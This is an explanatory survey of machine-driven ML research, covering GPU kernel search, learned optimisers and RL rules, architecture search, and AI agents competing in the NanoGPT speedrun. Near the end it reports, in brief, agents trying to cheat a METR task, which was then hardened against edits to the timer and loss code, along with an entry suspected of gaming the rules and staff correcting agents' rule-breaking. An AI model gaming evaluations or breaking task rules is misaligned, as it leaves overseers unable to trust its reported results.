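*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) describes TTT-Discover, which trains a language model on its own attempts at a single problem while it searches for a solution. AlphaEvolve, by contrast, changes the prompt between attempts but not the model. In each of TTT-Discover's 50 rounds, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, wrote 512 kernels, many of them starting from good earlier ones. The evaluator timed them, and training then made the model more likely to write the faster kinds.

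Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average score, but here only the best kernel counts. The team therefore gave each attempt $a$ with reward $R(a)$ the weight

$$w(a)=\frac{e^{\beta R(a)}}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]},$$

where the denominator is the average of $e^{\beta R}$ over the attempts. At $\beta=0$ every attempt has the same weight. As $\beta$ grows, the few fastest kernels dominate. With $\beta=3$, for instance, a kernel whose reward is one point higher has about 20 times the weight. Too large a $\beta$ makes training unstable, so the system adjusts it as it goes.

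The main test was TriMul, an operation from the protein-folding program AlphaFold. GPU MODE, a community of kernel programmers, had run a competition to speed it up, so the baselines were the best entries from human specialists. Yuksekgonul and colleagues timed kernels only on the H100 during the search, then ran the best one on three other chips, including AMD's MI300X.

| Chip | Best human entry (microseconds) | TTT-Discover (microseconds) | Time saved |
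|---|---:|---:|---:|
| H100 | 1,371 | 1,161 | 15% |
| A100 | 4,531 | 2,198 | 51% |
| B200 | 1,039 | 914 | 12% |
| MI300X | 2,516 | 1,556 | 38% |

The run cost around $500. When the same model made 25,600 attempts without the extra training, its best H100 kernel took 5,390 microseconds, slower than the fifth-best human entry. The competition's organisers explained that the winning kernel fuses the small operations around the matrix multiplications and uses NVIDIA's library for the multiplications themselves. The best human entries used a similar strategy but fused less. The organisers also warned that the kernel stores intermediate results in two-byte numbers, which the rules allowed but which could cause numerical problems in a full model.

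On a second competition task, an attention operation from DeepSeek's models, TTT-Discover did not significantly beat the top human entry.

Others soon improved on the TriMul record. *K-Search* (February 2026) reports 1,030 microseconds on an H100, and *EurekAgent* (June 2026) reports an A100 kernel about 10.8% faster than TTT-Discover's. *Evolving in Thought Space* (October 2026) reports a kernel that took 1,129 microseconds, almost the same as the leading public entry's 1,128. It also reports that TTT-Discover's kernel took 1,262 microseconds when rerun on the same system, instead of the published 1,161. This 9% difference came from the software setup alone and is as large as some of the improvements in this contest, so times from different papers don't give a reliable ranking.

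In March 2026, NVIDIA tested an agent against a harder baseline in *AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026). The agent worked on an attention kernel for the B200, one of the company's newest chips. The paper compares the agent's kernel with FlashAttention-4 and the kernel in cuDNN, NVIDIA's own library, each of which had taken experts months to optimise for this generation of chips. Both avoid writing the full table of scores between tokens to memory, so the easy savings had already been made.

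The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6. It could read manuals and the source code of FlashAttention-4, and it chose what to edit and when to run tests. A second process intervened when the agent got stuck. Over seven days, the agent tried more than 500 ideas and saved 40 versions. For causal attention, in which each token can use only earlier tokens, the final kernel was 0.4–3.5% faster than cuDNN and 5.0–10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4. Without that restriction, the kernel was about 2% faster than cuDNN on long inputs, but on short inputs the differences were within measurement noise.

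One of the agent's changes removed a check from an attention kernel. The kernel keeps running totals and has to rescale them whenever a larger score appears. Version 19 checked each time whether rescaling was necessary. Version 20 always rescales, multiplying by 1 when nothing has changed, because the extra multiplication takes less time than making groups of threads wait for the check. Without causal masking, version 20 was 8.1% faster than version 19.

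A 3.5% gain is impressive against this baseline, but if attention took up a fifth of a model's running time, the model would finish only about 0.7% sooner. The NVIDIA team also measured only the forward pass, so the result does not establish a gain for training. In the team's other experiments, the speedup again depended heavily on the baseline. Given seven days per task, the same agent achieved a speedup of up to 4.1× over an open-source library for a newer kind of attention, but cut the running time by only about 5% against another of NVIDIA's own libraries.

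### Kernels in production

Google deployed AlphaEvolve's tiling rule, and Meta has gone further by using KernelEvolve to write entire kernels for the models that choose advertisements on its services. *KernelEvolve* (KernelEvolve Team, 2025) describes how Meta deployed the system on NVIDIA and AMD chips and on MTIA, Meta's own accelerator. The system searches through a tree of candidate kernels, tests and profiles them, and looks up hardware documents as it works. It needs those documents for MTIA because language models were not trained on any public code for that chip.

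Meta reports that KernelEvolve achieved speedups of up to 17× over PyTorch in production use and cut development time from weeks to hours. The 17× figure is a best case against a baseline that is probably weak, and it can't be generalized to Meta's whole fleet. KernelEvolve also wrote correct versions of 160 standard PyTorch operations for each of three hardware platforms.

For Meta, having a kernel at all can matter more than having a fast one. Its advertising models use more than 200 operations to prepare data, and if a chip lacks a kernel for just one of them, Meta may have to prepare the data on separate servers. With that arrangement, 99% of requests to one production model finished within 97 milliseconds rather than 61, close to Meta's limit of 100. Even a mediocre kernel can remove the need for separate servers. An expert would need two to eight weeks to write and tune a kernel for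 each platform. Much of the benefit of using language models therefore comes from kernels that Meta might otherwise never have written.

This is strong evidence that agents can write kernels for real use, but weaker evidence that they contribute to AI research. The kernels mostly help Meta rank advertisements more cheaply, and they don't directly make the next language model faster to train.

Public records don't yet show a broader effect. In August 2026 METR examined seven long-running series of optimisation results, including the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly, and found no clear acceleration. METR had expected cheap methods like TTT-Discover to speed up progress and called the lack of such an effect a puzzle. None of the seven series measures GPU kernels specifically, and companies may be keeping their best kernels private.

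### Other chips and other input sizes

TTT-Discover's TriMul kernel is the best evidence that a gain can carry over between chips, since the search never timed it on three of the four chips in the table. The kernel makes fewer trips to memory, which saves time on almost any GPU and helps explain why the gain carried over. The team tried the same approach on the DeepSeek task, tuning on NVIDIA's H200 for a competition on AMD's MI300X, but didn't beat the specialists.

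Earlier results were also mixed. Ouyang and colleagues found that kernels written by DeepSeek R1 beat PyTorch on 36% of Level 2 tasks on one NVIDIA chip and 47% on another. Gains that depend on a chip's fine details should carry over least to other chips. In one of its later versions, for example, NVIDIA's agent moved a few registers, the chip's smallest and fastest storage slots, from one group of threads to others. This helped because the B200 has a fixed number of registers to divide among threads. Another chip may need a different split.

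Speedups can depend just as much on input size. When Lange and colleagues tested their kernels on shapes not used in the search, a block from an image network kept its speed advantage, but two simpler operations lost some of theirs. KernelBench can't detect this because each task has only one set of shapes. Specialising for one shape is legitimate if a training run uses it millions of times, but riskier in a service where prompts vary in length.

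Even a software update can change which kernel is faster. *Evolving in Thought Space* timed the same TriMul kernels under three versions of Triton, a language and compiler for GPU code. On the oldest version, one public entry took 1,163 microseconds and another took 1,278. On the newest, the first took 1,175 and the second took 1,131.

Poor transfer is less of a problem if a kernel can be rewritten quickly. NVIDIA's agent needed only about 30 minutes to adapt its attention kernel to grouped-query attention, a variant that many language models use to save memory. The adapted kernel was up to 7.0% faster than cuDNN, but it ran on the same chip as the original. Moving to a new generation of hardware takes more work. According to Ouyang and colleagues, experts took two years to bring FlashAttention to NVIDIA's Hopper chips after their release.

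## Architectures, optimisers and learning rules found by machine search

Researchers have also used machines to search for changes to how a model learns, such as a new architecture (the arrangement of the model's layers), a new optimiser, or a new rule for turning rewards into updates. Scoring one of these changes requires training a model, whereas a faster kernel does the same calculation in less time and can be scored in a fraction of a second. To save computing power, most searches use small models trained for a short time as proxies. An improvement on a proxy often shrinks or disappears in a full-sized model.

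### Architecture search and AutoML-Zero

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016), from Google, began the modern work. A controller, which was a small neural network, generated the design of another network one component at a time. The evaluator trained that network and measured its accuracy on held-back data, and reinforcement learning made the controller more likely to generate accurate designs. The best image classifier had an error rate of 3.65% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. Its error rate was 0.09 percentage points lower than that of the previous best design of a similar kind, and it ran 1.05 times as fast. According to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), the work used 800 GPUs for two weeks, or about 270,000 GPU-hours.

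Random search is a hard baseline to beat. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) picked designs at random and stopped training the weak ones early. This did at least as well as ENAS, a leading search method, on both of the field's standard tests, probably because people had built the search spaces from parts they already knew worked. Most designs in such a space are decent, so a more sophisticated search can improve only a little on random choice.

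*AutoML-Zero* (2020) removed most of that human help. It started from empty programs, changed them at random and kept the ones that scored best. It rediscovered two standard techniques on toy problems. The first was neural networks trained by gradient descent, which nudges each parameter in the direction that reduces the error. The second was a learning rate that falls over time, which it found when the researchers started it from an existing algorithm and gave it a task that needed faster learning.

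Architecture search led to some popular image classifiers, such as Google's EfficientNet, but language models still mostly use the Transformer, which people designed in 2017.

### Lion, an optimiser found by evolution

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, aimed to find an optimiser that would work on large models. The usual choice was AdamW, the Adam optimiser with weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero. The team wrote AdamW as a short program and used an evolutionary search to modify it. A mutation could insert a line, delete a line or change one of a line's inputs, using 45 mathematical functions. The search kept a population of 1,000 programs. At each step it picked two at random, mutated a copy of the better one and removed the oldest program in the population.

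Almost every program in this search space is useless. The same is true of AutoML-Zero's search space, but not of the hand-built spaces used in architecture search. The team tried more than 2 million random programs, and the best was still much worse than AdamW.

Each test took at most 20 minutes on one Google TPU chip. A search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs but ran only about a tenth of them, because the rest duplicated calculations it had already scored. The whole effort used about 3,000 chip-days.

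The target models could need more than 10,000 times as much computation as the proxies. Programs often kept improving on the proxies while getting worse on larger tasks, which the researchers call meta-overfitting. They therefore tested promising programs on a task 10 times larger, then tested those that still beat the baseline on a task 100 times larger. They also cleaned up the winning program by hand, removing an arcsine and a hyperbolic cosine that turned out not to matter.

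The result was Lion. For each parameter $w$, let $g_t$ be the gradient at step $t$, which gives the direction and steepness of the error. Leaving out a small correction for the first steps, AdamW computes

$$m_t=\beta_1 m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2 v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2,$$

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\left(\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon}+\lambda w_t\right).$$

Here $m$ is a running average of the gradient and $v$ a running average of its square. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the steps, $\lambda$ sets the weight decay, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Lion computes

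$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\left(\operatorname{sign}\big(\beta_1 m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t\big)+\lambda w_t\right),$$

$$m_t=\beta_2 m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t.$$

The sign function returns +1 or −1, so weight decay aside, Lion moves every parameter by exactly the learning rate $\eta$. If a parameter's gradient alternates between +1 and −0.8, its average is 0.1 and its typical size is about 0.9, so AdamW moves the parameter by about a tenth of $\eta$ per step. Lion takes a full step every time because the average is positive. Lion therefore needs a smaller learning rate, and it is harmed more by gradient noise large enough to flip the sign. Larger batches (more examples per step) reduce the noise.

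Lion also stores one running average per parameter instead of two. This cut the number of chips needed to train one image model from 16 to 8. Training steps were usually 2–15% faster.

The largest reported savings came from image models. Lion reached the same accuracy as AdamW with up to 5 times less computation in pre-training, and it trained an image generator with up to 2.3 times less. On two small text datasets it was 1.5 to 2 times as fast. But when Chen and colleagues trained language models of 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens each, they found no difference in perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text. The models trained with Lion scored slightly higher on question-answering and similar tests, though the team considers perplexity arguably the more reliable measure. They suggest that optimisers differ less on large, high-quality datasets.

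Independent comparisons two years later were less favourable. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned each of eleven optimisers separately on language models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They measured speedup by data, so an optimiser that needs 10 billion tokens to reach a loss (prediction error) that AdamW would reach with 14 billion has a speedup of 1.4×. Lion ranged from slightly ahead of AdamW to about 5% behind, and it fell further behind as models grew. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found that Lion could match or beat AdamW on a 124-million-parameter model with large batches, but scaled poorly at 720 million parameters even with large batches.

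Google deployed Lion in its model for predicting clicks on search ads, and MosaicML used Lion to train its open language model MPT-7B in 2023. Lion has not replaced AdamW, but it uses less memory, an advantage that a comparison by tokens does not measure.

### DiscoRL, a learned rule for reinforcement learning

The Lion optimiser is a formula that fits on two lines, while Google DeepMind's reinforcement learning rule, DiscoRL, uses a neural network in place of a formula (Oh, Kemaev et al., *Nature*, 2025).

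DQN, a well-known method, trains an agent (here, a network that plays a game for rewards) to predict how much reward each action will lead to. The target for each prediction is the reward just received plus the predicted value of the next situation. People chose both what the agent predicts and how to correct those predictions.

DiscoRL learns how to set the targets used to train an agent. The agent outputs probabilities for its next action, along with extra predictions that have no preassigned meaning. A second network, the meta-network, takes the agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input and outputs targets for both the probabilities and the predictions. The agent then adjusts its parameters to bring its outputs closer to those targets.

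The meta-network starts with random settings, so its first targets are useless. The researchers trained a large population of agents, each in its own game, all learning from the same meta-network. After a series of updates, they estimated how well each agent was doing. Because every update is differentiable, they could work backwards through the updates to find how a small change in the meta-network would have changed the agents' rewards, then make the changes that helped. This is closer to ordinary training than to AlphaEvolve's search, because it improves a single rule in small steps and never compares rival programs.

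The team first learned a rule called Disco57 on 57 Atari games. *Paper Notes* (2026), a reader's summary of the article, reports that Disco57 scored an interquartile mean of 13.86 on those games, higher than earlier rules designed by people. An interquartile mean is an average that leaves out the best and worst quarters of results. Researchers usually scale Atari scores so that random play gets 0 and a human player gets 1.

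New agents had to learn the games from scratch, but the rule, Disco57, had been tuned on these same 57 games. Better evidence comes from environments the search had not used, where Disco57 did well on ProcGen, whose levels a program generates, and on DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks. The team then added both to the search to produce a second rule, Disco103, and tested the two rules on the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the puzzle Sokoban. Across the benchmarks, Oh and colleagues report results that beat or were competitive with the best existing methods. The rules also worked for agents with many more parameters than those in the search, and they improved as the search included more varied games. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) had described an earlier rule that carried over from toy environments to Atari, though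 with more modest results.

Producing Disco103 took 2,048 TPU cores 60 hours, according to *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026). Gaspard also tested the released rule on six small tasks, with far shorter training than DiscoRL's developers had used and with simple numerical inputs instead of images. DQN beat it on four of the six. On the Atari game Q*bert, Disco103 scored about twice as much as DQN, but on Breakout it scored 1.55 to DQN's 9.18. The test was small, with five agents per task, but it suggests that the learned rule is not a safe replacement for an older method when training is short.

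Gaspard mainly wanted to replace the human-designed games with games that take little compute and are generated by random neural networks. His own rule, learned on 16 of these, beat an untrained rule on all 26 games he tried, but DQN beat it on all six human-designed games.

There is no public evidence that a developer has trained a widely used model with DiscoRL. Reinforcement learning is an important part of post-training language models, but DiscoRL's published tests all use games and similar environments.

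### Searches run by language models

Language models can propose changes to learning algorithms directly as code. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024), Lu, Chan and Holt applied this to preference optimisation, a form of post-training that uses pairs of answers where people preferred one to the other. Training minimises a loss that depends on $\rho$, a measure of how much more strongly the model favours the preferred answer than it did before training. A common choice is the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-\rho})$. The language model proposed alternative losses, an evaluator trained a model with each, and the scores went into the next prompt. The best result, DiscoPOP, blends the logistic loss with an exponential one, $e^{-\rho}$, using weights that depend on $\rho$.

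DiscoPOP performed as well as or better than existing methods and carried over to tasks not used in the search. It also avoided much of the proxy problem. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that the search scored each loss function on the final task itself. This is practical for post-training, but pre-training takes too much compute. Still, no developer of a leading model is known to use DiscoPOP.

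*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-ARCH, a system that searches for linear attention architectures and had to use proxies in its search. Its language models propose a design, write the code, fix errors and analyse the results, and they can look up ideas from about 100 research papers. Doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation needed for ordinary attention but only doubles it for linear attention.

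The system ran 1,773 experiments on models of 20 million parameters, each trained on a billion tokens. Of the designs tested, 1,350 beat DeltaNet, a human-designed baseline. The team retrained about 150 at 340 million parameters, called 105 of them state of the art, and trained the five best at 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens. In total, the project used about 20,000 GPU-hours, less than a tenth of what the 2016 architecture search used, though on newer hardware.

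The average accuracies, in percent, show how much the best finalist gained:

| Design at 1.3 billion parameters | Eight tests used in the search | Six new tests | All 14 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 |
| Mamba2 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
| Best ASI-ARCH design | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |

The lead over DeltaNet is 0.97 points, nearly three times the lead of Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison. But it comes almost entirely from the tests that guided the search, and on new tests it is only 0.25 points. Xu and colleagues argue that the gains do not come from overfitting to the search's tests, since the five finalists together still gained 0.29 points on new ones. That is evidence of some real improvement, but they gained 0.77 points on the old tests.

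The gains are also small compared with the swings in individual tests. Gated DeltaNet comes last in the table largely because it scored 6.6 points below DeltaNet on one set of yes-or-no questions, which alone lowers its average by almost half a point. Yet Alibaba used Gated DeltaNet, which was designed by people, for most of the attention layers in its Qwen3-Next model, according to the blog post *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*. There is no comparable report for any ASI-ARCH design.

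The finalists also processed 18–32% fewer training tokens per second than DeltaNet and needed 42–99% more memory. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so the new designs used more computing time. DeltaNet could have trained on more text in that time.

Much of the early criticism was about tone. The first version of the paper was titled *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, after the program that beat the world's best Go players. The forum post *ASI-ARCH: "Does this hold up?"* called the tone "pure hype". The researchers have since changed the title. In their own analysis, they used a language model to classify the components of all the designs by origin. It traced 52% to the human literature, 38% to the system's earlier experiments and only 10% to original ideas. Among the 105 best designs, the original share was under 7%.

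Some of what the system learned carried over to other models. The researchers had it distil its best designs into general rules and apply them to three other kinds of model at 340 million parameters. Average scores rose by 2.05 points for one, 0.35 for another and 0.14 for the third. The smaller gains were on designs that people had already optimised heavily. In a later test, GPT-5.5, rather than people, compiled the library of research ideas, and a short search using that library did about as well.

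### Why small wins shrink

A badly tuned baseline can make a new optimiser look faster than it is. Many papers compared new optimisers with AdamW at the learning rate used to train GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model of 100 million parameters, the same speedup that had been claimed for several new optimisers. Using the same settings for both optimisers doesn't solve the problem, because Lion works best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1.

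Short runs also favour different rules from long ones. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) evolved an optimiser on runs of only 500 steps. Like the Lion search, it arrived at sign-based updates. It set $\beta_2$ to 0.936, so the running average of squared gradients covers roughly the last 16 steps. AdamW's usual value of 0.999 covers about 1,000 steps, twice the length of the whole run, so a search on such short runs can't reveal the benefit of averaging over that many steps. In long runs, Semenov and colleagues got better results from AdamW with 0.999 than with the popular 0.95, and they suggest raising $\beta_2$ further as training gets longer.

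Training usually lowers the learning rate towards the end, and Wen and colleagues saw the ranking of optimisers change as it fell. An evaluator that stops training early to save money may therefore pick the wrong optimiser. Picking the best of a thousand noisy scores makes this worse, because the top score is probably partly luck.

An optimiser that needs less data may also not need less time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared AdamW with Muon, an optimiser designed by people, on small models. Muon did better in every comparison at equal data, but AdamW did better on language models at equal training time, because Muon's own calculations took up more than half of that time. Wen and colleagues report that better code can reduce this overhead to under 10%.

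Some of the lost speedup seems to be due to model size itself. When all the optimisers were carefully tuned, the best human-designed ones, including Muon and the related method SOAP, were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Wen and colleagues extended the trend and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion.

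Newer evidence makes that prediction doubtful. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that both optimisers consistently beat AdamW on models with several billion parameters, trained on trillions of tokens. They also stayed stable with batches of up to 100 million tokens, a size at which AdamW got worse. A small proxy can't show this kind of advantage, so a search that drops every candidate that doesn't win at small scale may discard rules that would help most in a large training run.

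## The NanoGPT speedrun: agents against a public human record

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public race to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People have competed in it since 2024, and AI agents joined in late 2025. The race produced Muon, one of the human-designed optimisers that beat AdamW on large models. It is a demanding test for an agent because a new entry has to beat the latest record, which people have already tuned heavily. It is also unusually open, since anyone can read the code behind every record.

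### The contest

In May 2024, Andrej Karpathy and other programmers reproduced the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, a version with 124 million parameters. Training took 45 minutes on eight H100 chips. In *Modded-NanoGPT*, Keller Jordan invited others to beat that time on the same hardware.

The model has to reach a loss of 3.28 on held-back text from FineWeb, a collection of web pages. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Since $e^{3.28}$ is about 27, the target corresponds to choosing among about 27 equally likely tokens. Entrants can't change the stream of training text, but they can change nearly everything else, including the architecture, the optimiser and the kernels.

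Two runs of the same program end with slightly different losses, so entrants must submit enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that the average loss meets the target. Machines also differ in speed. METR (2026) gives an example in which the official record was 86.10 seconds, but the record program took 86.74 seconds on the next entrant's machine. The new program took 86.22 seconds on that machine, and this 0.52-second improvement lowered the official record to 85.58 seconds.

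The record fell to about 3 minutes by January 2025 and stayed there until July. It fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds over the next three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. By March 2026 it was about 1 minute 26 seconds.

### What people found

METR separately classified the 77 records up to March 2026, over which 36 contributors made training about 31 times as fast. An analyst reviewed the code changes with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and labelled each record by where its idea came from and how deep it was.

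| Origin | Example | Combined speedup |
|---|---|---:|
| Imported directly from a paper or library | Using the FlashAttention 3 library | 6.7× |
| Adapted from existing work | Skip connections in a pattern borrowed from image networks | 3.0× |
| Invented in the speedrun | Muon | 1.6× |

The three factors multiply to the total, apart from rounding. On this multiplicative scale, techniques that people imported account for more than half of the progress.

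Most of the progress also came from fairly easy ideas. METR attributes about 21× to ideas it rated shallow or moderate, which leaves roughly 1.5× for the deeper ones. Record 12 cut the time by 30% by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released PyTorch tool for attention kernels. Record 7 saved about a minute by upgrading PyTorch.

Early entrants mostly adopted ideas from published research, and Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records. A third of the later records were inventions. METR had a language model estimate the hours behind each record, and by those estimates an invented change took about eight times as long per 1% of speedup as one taken from published research. The estimates are rough. For six records whose contributors METR interviewed, the model's total was about 37% too low.

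### Muon

Most of a language model's parameters sit in matrices. AdamW adjusts each number in a matrix separately, while Muon looks at the matrix as a whole. It starts from a running average of the gradient, $M$, which it can in principle split into three parts:

$$M=USV^{\top}.$$

Here $U$ and $V$ describe directions in which the matrix could change, and $S$ holds the strength of each. A plain update would change the matrix mostly along the strongest directions and very little along the weak ones. Muon uses approximately $UV^{\top}$ instead, which gives every direction about the same strength.

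Computing the three parts exactly would take too long. Muon therefore scales the matrix so that no strength $\sigma$ exceeds 1, then applies a formula five times that leaves the directions alone and changes each strength to

$$3.4445\,\sigma-4.7750\,\sigma^3+2.0315\,\sigma^5.$$

A strong direction with $\sigma=0.9$ ends at about 0.68, and a weak one with $\sigma=0.05$ ends at about 0.76. Neither is exactly 1, but Jordan found that this hardly matters. He chose coefficients that lift weak directions quickly, so the calculation needs few repetitions. It uses only matrix multiplications, which suit a GPU.

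Muon first appeared in record 3, which cut the time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. Jordan reports that in this setting it was about 1.5 times as data-efficient as Adam, used less memory and added less than 2% to the running time. Jordan and his collaborators had worked out many of Muon's details in an earlier race to train image classifiers.

According to METR, developers later used Muon in Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two Chinese language models thousands of times larger than the speedrun model. Companies relied on Muon in their own expensive training runs, which is the standard for a gain that transferred. No agent's speedrun record is known to have met that standard.

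Many human records probably wouldn't meet it either. Jordan doubts that some of the speedrun's tricks will work on large models, especially those that impose extra structure on the network, such as logit softcapping, which limits how extreme a model's raw scores for the next token can get. But some of the gains did carry over to a larger model. When he scaled up the October 2024 program to 1.5 billion parameters, the resulting model matched the GPT-2 model of that size on a common-sense test for $233 of computing, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version.

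### Records credited to agents

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tested whether agents could reproduce improvements that people had already made. For each of 19 records, an agent was given the previous record's code, with or without hints, and asked to reproduce the next improvement. Setting a new record is harder, since nobody knows in advance whether an improvement exists.

By March 2026 the official history credited four records to agents:

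- **Record 32.** Hiverge, from the company of the same name, improved the way the eight chips share work and the gates that control some of the network's skip connections.
- **Record 60.** Locus, from Intology, fused the softcapping and loss calculations into one kernel.
- **Record 69.** Aster, from Aster Lab, improved the way a kernel reads and writes memory.
- **Record 72.** Station, from Dualverse AI, kept the learning rate from falling as low as before and started training on shorter sequences.

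Station also found that the compiled code was ignoring a setting called `window_size`, a bug people had missed for months. Such bugs are easy to miss because the program still runs and the model still learns. Finding this one was useful research work, though it required no new theory of training.

METR rated all four records shallow to moderate and called none of them inventions. It points out that a random handful of recent human records would look much the same. Four records are too few to show a difference between agents and humans.

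It is also unclear how much of the work the agents did. Each record credits a person alongside the agent, and METR found no information about how closely that person directed the search, how many attempts failed or how much computing power the attempts used. Human entrants can also use AI without saying so, which METR considers a possible reason for some of the faster progress in late 2025 and early 2026.

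In its latest count, from August 2026, METR found five records credited to AI, which together account for a fairly small share of the progress. METR doesn't name the fifth. One candidate comes from Recursive, a company that builds systems to automate AI research. According to BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results*, Recursive's system cut the time from 79.7 seconds to 77.5, about 3%. AI researcher Jerry Tworek joked that everyone had at least a few nights of good sleep ahead, given how many tokens people had spent on the speedrun for so little.

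Hiverge made a larger gain in a similar speedrun for image classifiers. Entrants train a network on one A100 chip until it labels 94% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. Hiverge's system cut the record by about 23%, from 2.59 seconds to roughly 2. This was the newest acknowledged record as of August 2026, though METR doesn't consider the gain exceptionally large for this contest. A later entry made with Claude Fable has a claimed time of 1.828 seconds, but it is unacknowledged and there are concerns that it games the rules.

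Hiverge concluded from its record that breakthroughs no longer require domain expertise. METR is more cautious about such claims. A person may give the agent only a generic prompt, but expertise can still go into choosing the problem, training the model and checking the result.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Karpathy released autoresearch, a simple loop in which an agent tries to improve the code that trains a small language model. He also ran it on nanochat, his project for training small chatbots. As *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* describes it, the agent changes the training code, trains the model briefly and checks how well it predicts text it wasn't trained on, measured in bits per byte. If the score improves, the agent saves the change and builds on it; otherwise it returns to the previous version. One GPU can run about 12 experiments an hour.

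Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, a success rate of about 3%. Garry's List reports that in a run on eight H100s, the agent kept 29 changes from 276 experiments, or about 10%. Unlike AlphaEvolve, the agent builds only on changes that help immediately, so it can reject two changes that would have worked well together.

Karpathy then applied the 20 changes to a 24-layer model, twice as deep as the one used in the search. The time needed to match GPT-2 fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. This is good evidence of transfer by the standards of automated search, because gains found in runs of a few minutes persisted in a much longer run on a deeper model. However, the 11% is the combined effect of the 20 changes and doesn't show how much each contributed. The larger model was also very small compared with commercial ones.

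In a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in the speedrun's code, and the time fell again, from 1.80 hours to 1.65. Much of the agent's work was tuning, but some of the changes that helped added new connections to the network. Part of the credit for this round belongs to the people whose published speedrun work the agent drew on.

Other programmers set up a shared version of the task, with a small model and a fixed computing budget. Their best score was 0.9372 bits per byte, where lower is better. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reports that the company's system reached 0.9109 and could match the old score 1.3 times as fast. When the system started instead from a plain Transformer trained with AdamW, it improved the score from 1.059 to 0.9344. That gain was almost five times as large, but the final score was worse than that of the run that began from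 better code.

### Agents with more time and money

The official records don't show what the agents cost, so METR ran its own test. Using interviews and a language model's estimates, it first estimated that each 1% cut in training time since early 2025 had taken people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then let six models work alone on record 78, with up to $10,000 and five days each.

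METR re-ran the final programs and found that Claude Opus 4.8 had cut the speedrun time by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%. METR summarises such results as an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person make equal progress and above which the person makes more. The horizon was about $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. By comparison, METR puts the total cost of human labour on the speedrun at around $250,000.

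The horizon depends heavily on the estimate of human costs. If a 1% gain cost people $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would fall to $120, and if it cost them $10,000, the horizon would rise to $14,400. Contributors said in interviews that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed, which makes this cost hard to estimate. The measured gain, a small 1.5%, doesn't depend on that estimate.

The speedrun's maintainer said he would accept about 70% of the agents' ideas, but those accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He rejected changes that were fitted too closely to the exact target loss, such as freezing part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. He described most of the rest as "mostly fiddling with knobs", useful in the speedrun but less so for other models. His favourite was GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, which the agent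 found by timing the steps of its own training runs.

After agents tried to cheat in early versions of the task, METR made cheating harder by moving the timer and the loss calculation into files the agents couldn't edit.

Agents' recall of training data is harder to control. METR had first started its agents from record 12, set in November 2024, and found that they could already recall later improvements. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply known speedrun improvements, then added the technique from record 14. METR left those runs out of its results. It chose record 78 partly because none of the models could identify any later records when asked. An agent could still have learned a useful idea from a research paper, as human entrants often do.

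Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) shows more clearly how much agents borrow. The company, which trains open AI models, entered two agents in a separate track of the contest, where entrants may change only the optimiser and related settings. The program that needs the fewest training steps wins, however long each step takes.

In two weeks the two agents ran about 10,000 experiments and used around 14,000 chip-hours. The one running on Claude Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990. Both agents could read other entrants' proposed changes, and their best programs combined several variants of Muon that people had recently published. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. Staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to correct rule-breaking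 or restart an agent that had stopped.

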